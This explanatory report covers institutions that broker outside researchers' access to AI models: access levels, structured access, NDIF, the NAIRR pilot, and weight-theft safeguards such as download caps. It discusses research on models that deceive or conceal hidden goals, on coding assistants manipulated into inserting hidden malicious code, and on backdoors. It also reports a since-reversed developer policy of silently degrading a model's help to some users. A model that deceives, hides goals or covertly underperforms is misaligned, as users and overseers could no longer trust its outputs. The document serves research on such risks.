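# Intermediary institutions that broker researchers' access to powerful AI models

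## What an access intermediary does and why researchers want one

An access intermediary is a body that stands between the developer of an AI model and the outside researchers who want to study it. It may run the model on its own computers, choose which researchers can use it, pay for that use, or protect the developer's secrets during the research. Governments and universities run some of these bodies, and policy researchers have proposed others. Researchers want them because the developers of the strongest models now mostly keep those models on their own servers. Outsiders reach the models through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send requests and receive replies.

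Suppose a university team wants to know whether anything inside one of these models differs when it deceives, meaning that it makes a statement that contradicts its own information. The team can send a prompt asking whether the model has a hidden goal, but a model with no hidden goal and a model trained to conceal one can give exactly the same answer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares two models that made the same denial, one truthfully and one not. The text did not show which denial was true, but a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the models, separated the two almost perfectly. The researchers could train the probe because they worked on models that anyone can download and inspect.

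The university team can still look for signs of lying with prompts alone. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a method that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions and looks for a pattern in the replies. Probes are not reliable lie detectors. Some flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses the open question of whether any consistent internal mechanism is at work whenever a model deceives. Some comparisons favor probes, and others favor methods that read only text. But without access to a probe, the team lacks a second line of evidence that does not depend on the model's own account of itself.

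### Levels of access

A language model is essentially a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for download and keep those of closed models to themselves. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces further numbers, called activations, before any text comes out. The FAR.AI probes read these activations. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour.

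Researchers sort access into three levels, with names from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. It allows the follow-up-question test, or an experiment in which the team asks one question in a thousand wordings and counts how often the answer changes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit, since the results come from the actual system and match how it behaves in use.

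Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a rare and dangerous answer is. With black-box access, they would have to keep sampling until the answer appeared.

White-box access is full access to a model, including its weights and activations and the freedom to retrain it or change its internal values while it runs. With this access, the team could train its deception probe, suppress the activations the probe relies on, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This last test shows whether the signal affects the model's behaviour or only accompanies deception, but researchers often leave it out even when they have the access. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which studied one small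 open model, Llama-3.1-8B, lists the missing test among its limitations, along with doubt about whether its results carry over to other models.

The boundaries between the levels are not settled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box access, and reserves "white-box" for access that also lets researchers rewrite the training objective. An offer of "grey-box access" might therefore mean a handful of probabilities or most of what the deception study needs, so it is worth asking which.

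Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which a researcher can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This is the most interesting case for intermediaries because it lets researchers study a model without possessing it. They add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

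All of this is ordinary inside the companies. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model (the safety document that accompanies the model) included white-box analyses, among them large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during training.

### Research that outsiders did not do

The best-documented account of how closed models limit outside researchers is Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They collected 66 AI safety papers published since 2020, starting with papers from five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them, and recorded how each team had accessed the model it studied. They then interviewed twelve researchers, most for about half an hour.

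The taxonomy drawn up to code the papers has five categories. Sampling covers prompting a model and seeing its outputs, including their probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training. Inspecting means observing weights, activations and other internals, and modifying means changing them in place. "Meta" covers everything around the model, such as its training data, snapshots from different stages of training, and related models of different sizes. The scheme is finer than the black, grey and white bands, and it shows that access does not rise along a single scale. For example, a researcher might switch off part of a model without seeing the values there.

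Of the 37 industry papers, 26 studied models the researchers had internal access to. Of the 18 academic papers, one did; ten used open models, five used an API, and two used a mixture. No paper on interpretability (trying to explain a model's inner workings) or alignment (trying to make models behave as people intend) relied on an API alone. Because the sample began with company publications, these proportions cannot be generalized to the whole field. The survey also covers only finished papers, so it misses projects that never began.

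Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that access had helped decide which projects they pursued. One spoke of "entire projects" that the lab had set aside. Another wanted to compare two ways of fine-tuning a commercial model, but its API supported only one. A third studied how models handle variable binding, in which a user assigns meanings to X and Y and then uses those labels in the rest of the conversation. The large closed models did this easily and the open ones struggled, so the researcher doubted whether it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that could barely do the task. Interviewees also complained about missing information, for instance that a provider might swap the model halfway through an analysis without notice. One thought research on deception would be much easier with access to internals that was "independent of what the model says".

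But interviewees also thought that much evaluation work needed only sampling, and several doubted that methods based on internals were mature enough to use on the largest models. Bucknall and Trager therefore left inspection of internals out of the "research API" they recommended that developers build. That judgement is now dated, because the FAR.AI team has trained its probes on an open model of 397 billion parameters. The methods now run at a scale where, in 2023, researchers said they would not know what to do with the access. The gap between what insiders and outsiders can study also has other sources, including models that developers use internally before, or without, releasing them.

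### What each side fears

Developers have several reasons to refuse researchers access. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. Deeper access can also expose parts of the model without theft. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and architecture. Competitors can also train an imitation on a model's answers. A version without safety training is often the most informative one to test, but it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Researchers may also publish alarming findings that embarrass the developer, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues judge that safeguards familiar from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised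 reading rooms, can probably contain these risks, but they argue by analogy and did not test the safeguards on a model.

Researchers worry first that a model will refuse their requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues left Anthropic's Opus 5.5 out of one comparison because it blocked too many. Refusals are at least visible, but some limits may not be. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in another Anthropic system card, under which the company would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development without telling users. A day later, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) relayed the company's apology and its decision to make the limits visible. The card's examples concerned building models, which is fairly different from studying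 deception. Still, an outside researcher who suspects a hidden limit cannot tell whether a model performed poorly because it is weak or because it was limited, so the measurement is unreliable.

Researchers also worry about losing their accounts altogether. Developers can monitor how customers use a model and cut off those who break the rules, and studies of dangerous behaviour produce prompts that look like rule-breaking. A government may also make that decision instead of the developer. In July 2026, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models, and a British parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026).

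Developers' influence over what researchers publish is harder to document. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers share sensitive details about a model only with the most trusted researchers, on condition that they pass nothing on, and acknowledged that this could limit what those researchers publish. Researchers who need a developer's goodwill for their next project also have a motive to soften their findings, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

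### Structured access

The attempt to reconcile these fears has been called structured access since 2022. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) noted that AI developers had been debating which information to publish and which to withhold, and argued that for software this choice has no good answer. Users need enough information to run the model, but with that information they can do anything with it, including removing its safeguards, and the developer can never take the files back. If the model stays on a server, people can use it without holding the information they would need to rebuild it.

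Structured access therefore combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by retraining or copying the model. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which approved customers accessed through an API under rules about permitted uses.

Shevlane saw that research would need more than this and outlined two options. A researcher could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. The university team, for example, would submit the code that trains its deception probe and receive an accuracy score without seeing any activations. Alternatively, the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model.

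Almost as an afterthought, Shevlane suggested that because running such a service is expensive, a central hub could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide which capabilities to open to whom. He called it a "GitHub for structured access," after the website where programmers share code. The hub was mainly for developers too small to build their own service, including academic labs. Today, however, the models researchers most want belong to companies that can easily afford an API but may see little reason to let an intermediary run it.

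Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, replying that publishing a model gives every user freedom but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Shevlane argued that collective control needs an institution, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. This argument is persuasive to a point, but it depends on such an institution existing, and OpenAI set the terms for GPT-3 by itself.

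*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) suggested that the US National AI Research Resource, a public programme that supplies researchers with computing and AI tools, might standardise the protocol. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) cited structured access as an academic idea that had already shaped policy debate. By then, Bucknall and Trager had proposed a trusted third party between developers and researchers, and warned that it might breach competition law or further entrench the leading companies.

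### Five jobs and four questions

An intermediary can vet people, host models, pay for use, secure the work and settle disputes. It need not do all five, and each would affect the university team differently.

An intermediary vets researchers by checking who they are, what they plan to do and whether they can keep information confidential, so that the developer does not have to judge every applicant. After Anthropic's reversal in June, the AI researcher who writes as natolambert asked, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, for a programme that would give academics and non-profit staff the models without the safeguards. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and Bucknall and Trager expected hard arguments over what counts as research.

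Hosting matters for open models too, because the largest are difficult to run on a university's own machines. Payment covers the large number of samples needed for statistical analysis, which one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager could get "pretty expensive". If an intermediary only pays, however, the deception team is still limited to sending prompts, though for free. To secure the work, the intermediary runs the team's code where the weights are stored, keeps a log, and checks what leaves the system. When a developer suspends an account during a study or wants a paper delayed, a third party can hear both sides, so that the developer doesn't decide the dispute alone.

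Access arrangements differ in four main ways. Who holds the weights determines whom the developer must trust. Who admits researchers determines whether a developer can shut out its critics. Who pays affects whose wishes the intermediary will heed, and what the researcher can see determines whether an experiment like the deception study is possible. The table compares the main arrangements on these points, with a developer's own scheme at the top for comparison. *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's scheme would start with 10,000 academics.

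| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who admits researchers | Who pays | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own programme | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually prompts and outputs |
| Public hosting of open models | Host, from a public copy | Host | Mostly public grants | Activations, with the power to change them |
| Public allocation of donated access | Developer, if the model is closed | Public programme | Developers in kind, plus public money | Usually prompts and outputs |
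| Government institute as conduit | Usually the developer | Institute, within the developer's terms | Government and developer | Whatever the developer agrees to pass on |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Developers | Clearinghouse | Open question | Varies with each agreement |
| Neutral host for closed weights (proposed) | Host | Host, under contract | Open question | Up to full internals, without a copy |
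| Secure hardware | Developer or host, inside a sealed processor | Parties to the agreement | Parties to the agreement | Only results that both sides approved beforehand |

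## The National Deep Inference Fabric: public hosting of open models

An intermediary can host an open-weight model without negotiating with the company that trained it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this in the United States. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF and hosts large open models on a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. Researchers can read and change the models' activations over the internet for free, and they write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same team.

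Public hosting of open models removes most of the obstacles for the university team studying deception. No developer vets the team's application, suspends its account or asks for changes to its paper, and no company can replace the model halfway through the analysis. The team has white-box access, so it can run its entire probe experiment. The host also has little power over researchers, because the weights and software are both public. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, released the code for the server as well as the library. A researcher whom NDIF turned away could run the same experiment on other machines, given the money, and another university could open a second service, options that a host of closed models can't offer.

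There is also evidence that researchers need this help. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models from the citations of one review, and recorded the largest model each paper studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%, although much better open models existed by then. The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020 the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Some of this is probably choice, since small models are quick to work with and other people have already mapped parts of them. Secrecy isn't a cause, because all of these weights were available for download. The other likely causes are cost and engineering difficulty.

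### The cost of running a very large model

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes (GB) at the usual 2 bytes each. A high-end graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, commonly has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least eleven GPUs. Running the model takes more than that, because activations also need memory. A server usually has at most eight GPUs, so the model has to be split across two or more servers.

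Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped laboratory at about 70 billion weights. Beyond that, researchers have to fit their experiment into the code that splits the model across machines, which is a specialised job. For a model with 405 billion weights, storing each weight in 1 byte would cut the total to 405 GB and the minimum to six GPUs, but it would slightly alter the numbers an interpretability researcher wants to study.

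If twenty teams each ran their own copy of the 405-billion-weight model, they would need at least 220 GPUs, most of which would sit idle while people read results and rewrote code. One shared copy would need about eleven.

Sharing a hosted model works because most experiments are short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard experiment, swapping activations between prompts, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On their own machine, loading the model took 43.6 seconds and the experiment took 2.0 seconds, so loading accounted for about 96% of the time for a single run. On NDIF, where the model was already in memory, setup took 0.7 seconds and the experiment took 2.4 seconds.

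The extra fraction of a second per run comes from sending the request over a network. By these timings, a team that already had a suitable machine would save time by running the model locally if it needed more than roughly 110 runs in a row. For the 8-billion-weight version, the remote experiment took three times as long as the local one (1.0 seconds against 0.33), and a single good GPU can hold that model. The case for public hosting is therefore strongest for models that a university can't run at all.

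### How an experiment reaches the model

In one of the paper's examples of using this access, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". If the researcher doesn't intervene, the model completes the Louvre sentence with "Paris".

The experiment replaces the layer-5 activation at the end of "Louvre" with the layer-5 activation from the end of "Colosseum". Every later layer then computes from the altered value, and the model answers "Rome". That one activation evidently contains enough information about the landmark for the later layers to pick the city. Researchers call this technique activation patching. The deception team could use a similar method to test the signal that its probe reads.

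To run this on NDIF, the researcher first installs NNsight and registers for a free key, as NDIF's *Get Started* explains. The library downloads only a list of the model's layers and their shapes, not its weights, so an ordinary laptop is enough. Inside a marked block of code, the researcher writes the swap in one line and flags the model's output to be saved. Setting "remote=True" sends the block to NDIF.

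In the 2024 design, NNsight turns the block into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, a list of operations with links showing which of the model's internal values each operation reads and which it overwrites. In the example, the graph reads layer 5's output for the Colosseum sentence and overwrites part of layer 5's output for the Louvre sentence. The links may not form a loop, so a value from layer 20 cannot change layer 5 during the same run. The library sends the graph as structured text to an NDIF server, which queues it and passes it to the machines that hold the right model.

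Those machines then run the prompts through the model once, from the first layer to the last, which is called a forward pass. When a model is spread over many GPUs, each GPU holds a slice of it and receives the whole graph. At layer 5 the system gathers the slices of the activation, makes the swap on the complete value, divides the result again and continues. At the end it keeps only the values that the researcher marked. The library on the laptop fetches these, and the researcher's code picks the most likely next word.

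Sending the experiment to the model also avoids a lot of network traffic. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model over many people's computers, and a researcher who wants to edit an activation has to download it, change it and send it back. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested private copies of both systems, they were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

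The library has since changed. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, runs ordinary Python code alongside the forward pass, according to NNsight. The code waits until the model reaches the layer it needs, receives the real value and can edit it before the model continues. A researcher can therefore write a condition into the experiment, for example to switch off a late layer only if an earlier activation is below some threshold. The code must now request layers in the order the model runs them, so a request for layer 5 followed by one for layer 2 fails. Researchers can also bundle several runs into one request, according to the current guide to NNsight, so that they wait in the queue only once.

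Researchers can also train small components on the server. The 2024 paper includes sample code for training a simple probe on Llama 3.1 405B and a small add-on to the 70-billion-weight model. The deception team could train its probe on the server too and download only the finished probe, which would be far smaller than the activations used to train it.

### How users share one copy

On NDIF, an edit to a shared model applies only to the request that contains it, so one user's edits don't affect another's work. Users cannot change the shared weights directly, and experiments that modify weights use a copy.

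In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, users also took turns. The team simulated up to 100 people sending requests at once to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, each asking for the output of one random layer. The median wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. These were about the smallest requests possible, so people training probes on a much larger model would presumably wait far longer. The team planned to combine several users' prompts in one forward pass while restricting each user's code to that user's prompts.

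Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast their design with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers run any code they like on a hosted model. That freedom makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. A server that accepts only a list of known operations is easier to protect than one that runs users' own programs, but the contrast has weakened since 2024 because NNsight has moved towards ordinary Python. NDIF therefore needs some other barrier between users, such as a sandbox that confines each program. If that barrier failed, it would spoil some experiments on open models, but a host of closed weights would have much more to lose.

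The weights of open models are free to download, so hosting them raises concerns about licences more than theft. Some developers release weights only to people who have accepted their terms on Hugging Face, where many developers publish models. NNsight fetches its skeleton of the model from the same site, so a user without the developer's approval cannot send a request for that model. Developers of such models therefore keep some control over who uses them on NDIF, but they cannot approve or refuse individual experiments.

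### Money, machines and use

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million to build NDIF. The stated aim was to let US researchers see the internal computations of very large language models, which NSF described as impossible in academia at the time. According to the announcement, NDIF would use DeltaAI, a computing cluster for AI research at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit DeltaAI as their main source of computing.

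The service now runs on Delta, another machine at the same centre, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Delta too is part of NSF's computing programme, so both the staff and the machines depend on NSF. NDIF also lists the US National AI Research Resource among its supporters.

NDIF has little GPU memory relative to the size of the models it offers. An unofficial copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40 GPUs each. The H200s have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, which is enough for Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) but not for that model and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) at the same time.

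This probably explains why the page labels the two largest models "warm" and the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 "hot". If "warm" means that NDIF loads the model on request, researchers lose part of the advantage of an always-running copy for the models they are least able to run elsewhere.

The selection is also fairly old. Besides the Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. None of these came out after August 2025, and developers have since released stronger open-weight models. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other open models, including snapshots from different stages of a model's training. Bucknall and Trager listed such snapshots among the things outside researchers lacked. However, one of the largest new models would compete with everything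 else on the system for NDIF's limited hardware.

NDIF counts more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. One NDIF page lists 32 papers as research that used the service, while the copy of the home page gives more than 110 papers. The larger number covers NDIF and NNsight together, and it may include many papers whose researchers ran the NNsight library on their own computers. All of these figures come from the project itself. The 32 papers are the better guide to what the hosting has produced. That is a modest number for a national facility, though it leaves out students and unfinished work.

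Almost anyone can use the software, but to open an account for the free computing, a researcher needs a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. People who don't program can use a browser tool called Workbench. NDIF says it offers training through a partnership with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF's 2025 advisory board has eleven members, all from universities or their computing centres and none from AI developers. Its access to the models doesn't depend on a favour that a developer could later withdraw.

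### Argonne's inference service

Public hosting doesn't always include access to internals. Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, also runs open-weight models for scientists. The trade publication Executive Gov reported in 2026 that its inference service provides "cloud-like access" to Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, as well as computer-vision models, models for particular sciences and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. The service supports the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy initiative to build a national platform for science.

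Its main purpose is to let scientists use models as tools. A chemist who wants a model to sort papers or write code needs only the answers. Executive Gov's description doesn't mention reading or changing activations, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that the standard programs for serving a model to many users, such as vLLM, provide only black-box access. The deception team should therefore expect only to send prompts and read outputs at Argonne. The team would save money but would not get the second line of evidence it wants.

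If so, the limit comes from the software and could change. Argonne already has the weights and would not need a developer's permission. NNsight now works with vLLM, so a laboratory that serves models with vLLM could in principle give researchers access to their internals too. However, experiments that stop a model in the middle of a run are harder to schedule than ordinary prompts.

### The closed models

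The main objection to NDIF is that it can't host the strongest models, because they are closed. A finding about deception in Llama 3.1 may not hold for a newer and more capable model with different training. Outside researchers also can't use NDIF to check a company's safety claims about its own closed model. This limitation matters less for research on methods. Researchers studying deception could use an open model to work out which kinds of probe fail, and the results would be useful to anyone who later gained access to a closed one. The researchers would still need someone to grant them that access.

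Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a "key limitation", but they argue that their design also suits closed models because researchers never receive the weights. A company could run the same server on its own machines, keep its model secret, and let outsiders send experiments to it. They call this technically feasible and encourage commercial providers to offer it as part of their products. This would give researchers what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. But the design gives companies no reason to offer it, and a developer that ran the server itself would still decide who could use it.

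NDIF's director had already sketched a larger plan in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024). Like Shevlane, Bau looked for a middle way between keeping models secret and publishing them. As an example of the danger of publishing, Bau cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer could not recall after people used it to make sexual images of children.

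Bau proposed a network of hosts that all use the same NNsight interface. Some would have technical protections against the theft of closed weights. Others would be disinterested third parties, and the NSF-funded service would fill this role at first. Bau expected the third parties to also appeal to companies that build products on a large model, since those companies may not want to give their training data to a developer that could become a competitor.

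The main technical protection is a limit on how much data can leave the server. Researchers work on the server and need to download very little, so the host can set a low limit without hindering them. Bau argued that copying a very large model would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years, and that an alert host would notice the attempt.

To make stealing all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B take a year, the host would have to limit total downloads to about 2.2 GB a day, or 22 MB each for 100 active users. The Louvre experiment fits easily within that limit if the researcher saves only the answer. A project that downloads activations from every layer for thousands of prompts would exceed it and have to do its analysis on the server. The limit would have to be even stricter if a thief could make do with a compressed copy or could reconstruct weights from activations.

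Bau described the NSF-funded service as a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions, with research on open models as its first achievable goal. The hosting has not gone beyond that goal, since every model on the service is open for public use, according to NDIF.

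## The US National AI Research Resource: allocating donated model access

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, data, software and AI models. Unlike NDIF, it can offer closed models, because their developers donate access. NAIRR owns almost none of the resources it provides. Federal agencies own the supercomputers, companies and non-profits supply cloud computing and models, and NAIRR runs the application process.

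Congress asked for a plan in a 2020 law, and a task force with equal numbers of members from government, universities and private organisations wrote one. NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024 with 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. By early 2026 NSF was working with 13 other agencies and 28 partners.

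Only federal agencies sit on the pilot's steering committee, according to NAIRR Pilot. Agency staff in a programme office recruit partners and write the policies, and teams working under federal grants handle applications, the website and user support. Companies decide what to donate and for what purpose, and they help match projects with resources.

### From proposal to model

Suppose the university team studying deception applies for credits to use a closed model. Everyone on the team must work in the United States for an eligible institution, but most resources don't require US citizenship. In a proposal of up to three pages, the team states its scientific goal, calculates how much access it needs, and describes its members and the help they want. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that NAIRR doesn't fund the research itself, so the team needs other money for salaries.

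Reviewers assess proposals about once a month. At least two read each proposal and judge whether it fits the programme's focus areas, the method is feasible, the team is ready to start and the resource estimate is reasonable. This is an advantage over a developer's own programme, where the company picks the researchers, because a team that has criticised the developer has its scientific merit judged by someone else.

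A committee then matches the successful proposals to resources. It includes a representative of every resource provider, including the companies, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). Dahan works in the pilot's coordination office. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from non-government partners. The deception team can't use this option, because closed models come only from companies. A developer and its competitors may therefore learn about a study of the developer's model before the study begins. Even for teams that qualify, the protection ends with the award, because the pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, title, abstract and resources.

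The committee can also change the amount or type of resource a project receives. If a good project needs more than a resource has left, the pilot moves it to one with enough capacity. This works well for computing, since most programs will run on another machine, but a study of deception in Claude would become a different study if it moved to an OpenAI model.

The promised wait for a decision has grown. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* reproduces a 2024 call that promised decisions by the end of the month for proposals submitted by the 15th. The pilot's FAQ later moved this to the end of the following month, and Dahan and colleagues say successful applicants wait up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up access. A team could therefore wait nearly four months to send its first prompt, which matters when developers replace their models so often. Small projects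 can use a quicker route, the start-up request, which gets an answer within two weeks. It covers one resource for up to three months and needs only an online form and an optional page of explanation.

After the award, the team works directly with the partner's service. The team's prompts go to the developer's servers, where the developer can see them. The pilot leaves privacy and security to each provider, so protections vary by resource.

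### What the partners pledged

The largest pledges were for computing. The table gives the offers most relevant to studying models, with NVIDIA's for comparison, as NSF lists them.

| Partner | Pledge | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
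| Anthropic | Claude through its API for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, with access to leading models | Broad, including trustworthy AI and health research |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers | Research on its Llama models, within their licences |
| Groq | Its service for running models, for up to 10 teams | Not restricted to a subject |
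| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | Computing, software and training for users |

Among the developers of closed models, only OpenAI reserved credits for research on AI itself. Anthropic's ten climate researchers would use Claude as a tool, much as scientists use the models at Argonne. The deception team wouldn't have qualified for Anthropic's original offer. NSF had expected some people to study the models. At the launch, FedScoop reported, an NSF official gave the example of a researcher who wants a large model for research on validation and verification.

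Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits, which it says researchers can spend on renting GPUs, on OpenAI's models or on other models in a catalogue of more than a thousand. Its contribution to model access is therefore at most $20 million, and the actual amount depends on what researchers chose to buy.

OpenAI's two pledges total $1.25 million, about a nineteenth of the value of the cloud computing NVIDIA offered. Other partners offered additional computing, including one pledge of a million GPU-hours. The government machines on the pilot's list also contain about 1,360 NVIDIA H100 or Grace Hopper chips, based on counts by Dahan and colleagues, although NAIRR's users share these machines with other researchers. Access to open models needs no application, according to NSF's brochure for the pilot, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, but researchers apply for the computing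 to run them.

Dollar totals exaggerate the shortage, because prompting a model costs much less than training one. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request, marked "excellent", for $16,000 of OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions on a public data website with about a million monthly users. The request prices input at $5 and output at $15 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill. It puts the monthly cost at $1,335, though its own figures give $1,375. OpenAI's $1 million would pay for about 60 such requests.

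At the same prices, the deception team could run 1,000 prompts through the model 100 times each for about $550, assuming 200 tokens per prompt and 300 per answer. Saving that amount would hardly justify writing a three-page proposal and waiting several months. Donated credits matter more for larger studies, such as those that run a model as an agent through long tasks, and for students with no budget.

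The supply also depends on the donors. Michael and Middelkoop, in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues, in January 2026, list the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Neither gives a reason, and the companies may have already provided everything they promised. The NVIDIA service was the largest single donation with a published dollar value. The model services from Anthropic, Groq, OpenAI and SambaNova were still listed in January 2026. A month later, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from UCR Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside, still advertised API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to the university's staff.

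Partners can also add offers on subjects they choose. In the pilot's Deep Partnerships track, companies work closely with selected teams. Microsoft's 2025 offer was up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drugs, new materials and chip design, according to *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) from AIM-AHEAD, a health-research consortium. That is more than three times OpenAI's whole pledge for safety research. The chip design work was to be done "through trustworthy agentic systems", but its aim was to produce better chips.

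### How much model access researchers used

The pilot made its first 35 awards in 2024 (FedScoop, *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). By April 2025 it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) by Antypas, who directed the office. By early 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students (NSF, *NAIRR at 2 years*). In September 2026, NSF put the number of research projects above 800.

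None of these totals separates access to models from access to computers. Antypas comes closest, with a count from the end of March 2025 in which agencies supported 266 projects and industry supported 172, with some projects in both groups. Only industry provides closed models, so probably no more than 172 projects had received access to them by then. Many of the 172 must have received cloud computing or software instead. Antypas groups model access with classroom awards and unusual hardware under "other projects".

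These NSF summaries don't include totals for the credits that researchers requested from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, or for the credits they spent. Dahan and colleagues point to a page on the pilot's website that lists past awards and the resources each one received. Someone could count the model awards there, but the count would leave out rejected requests and unspent credits, which would show whether researchers wanted more than the companies gave. Antypas reports that about 80% of partners' resources were in use after the first year but doesn't say which were unused, so the figure is only a weak clue about demand for model credits.

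The same gap affects the more interesting number, how many projects studied models instead of using them. The only evidence is the projects that NSF chose to describe, which are hardly a random sample. Of the five in its two-year review, one trains a model to recognise farm pests and another plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. The other three bear on how AI systems work or fail:

- A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal, and found that the risk was real.
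- Researchers at Cornell built KnotGym, a simulated world in which models try to tie and untie knots. The models did well on simple untying and worse as the knots became more complex.
- The third was NDIF, which NSF describes as using NAIRR resources.

All three relied on computing time. Two projects that Antypas highlights probably did too, one on removing hidden triggers (called backdoors) from models and one on whether language models stay accurate and robust when compressed. Researchers studying either subject usually have to alter a model, which they can't do by sending prompts.

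NAIRR therefore offers two kinds of model access. GPU time, which is in larger supply, gives a team white-box access to an open model, while credits for a closed model allow only prompts and answers. The deception team would do better to request time on DeltaAI, a government-funded machine with 456 GPUs, where it could train and test its probe. It could also ask to keep its proposal hidden from the companies. It would use closed-model credits, if at all, to check whether the behaviour it found in an open model also appears in a stronger one.

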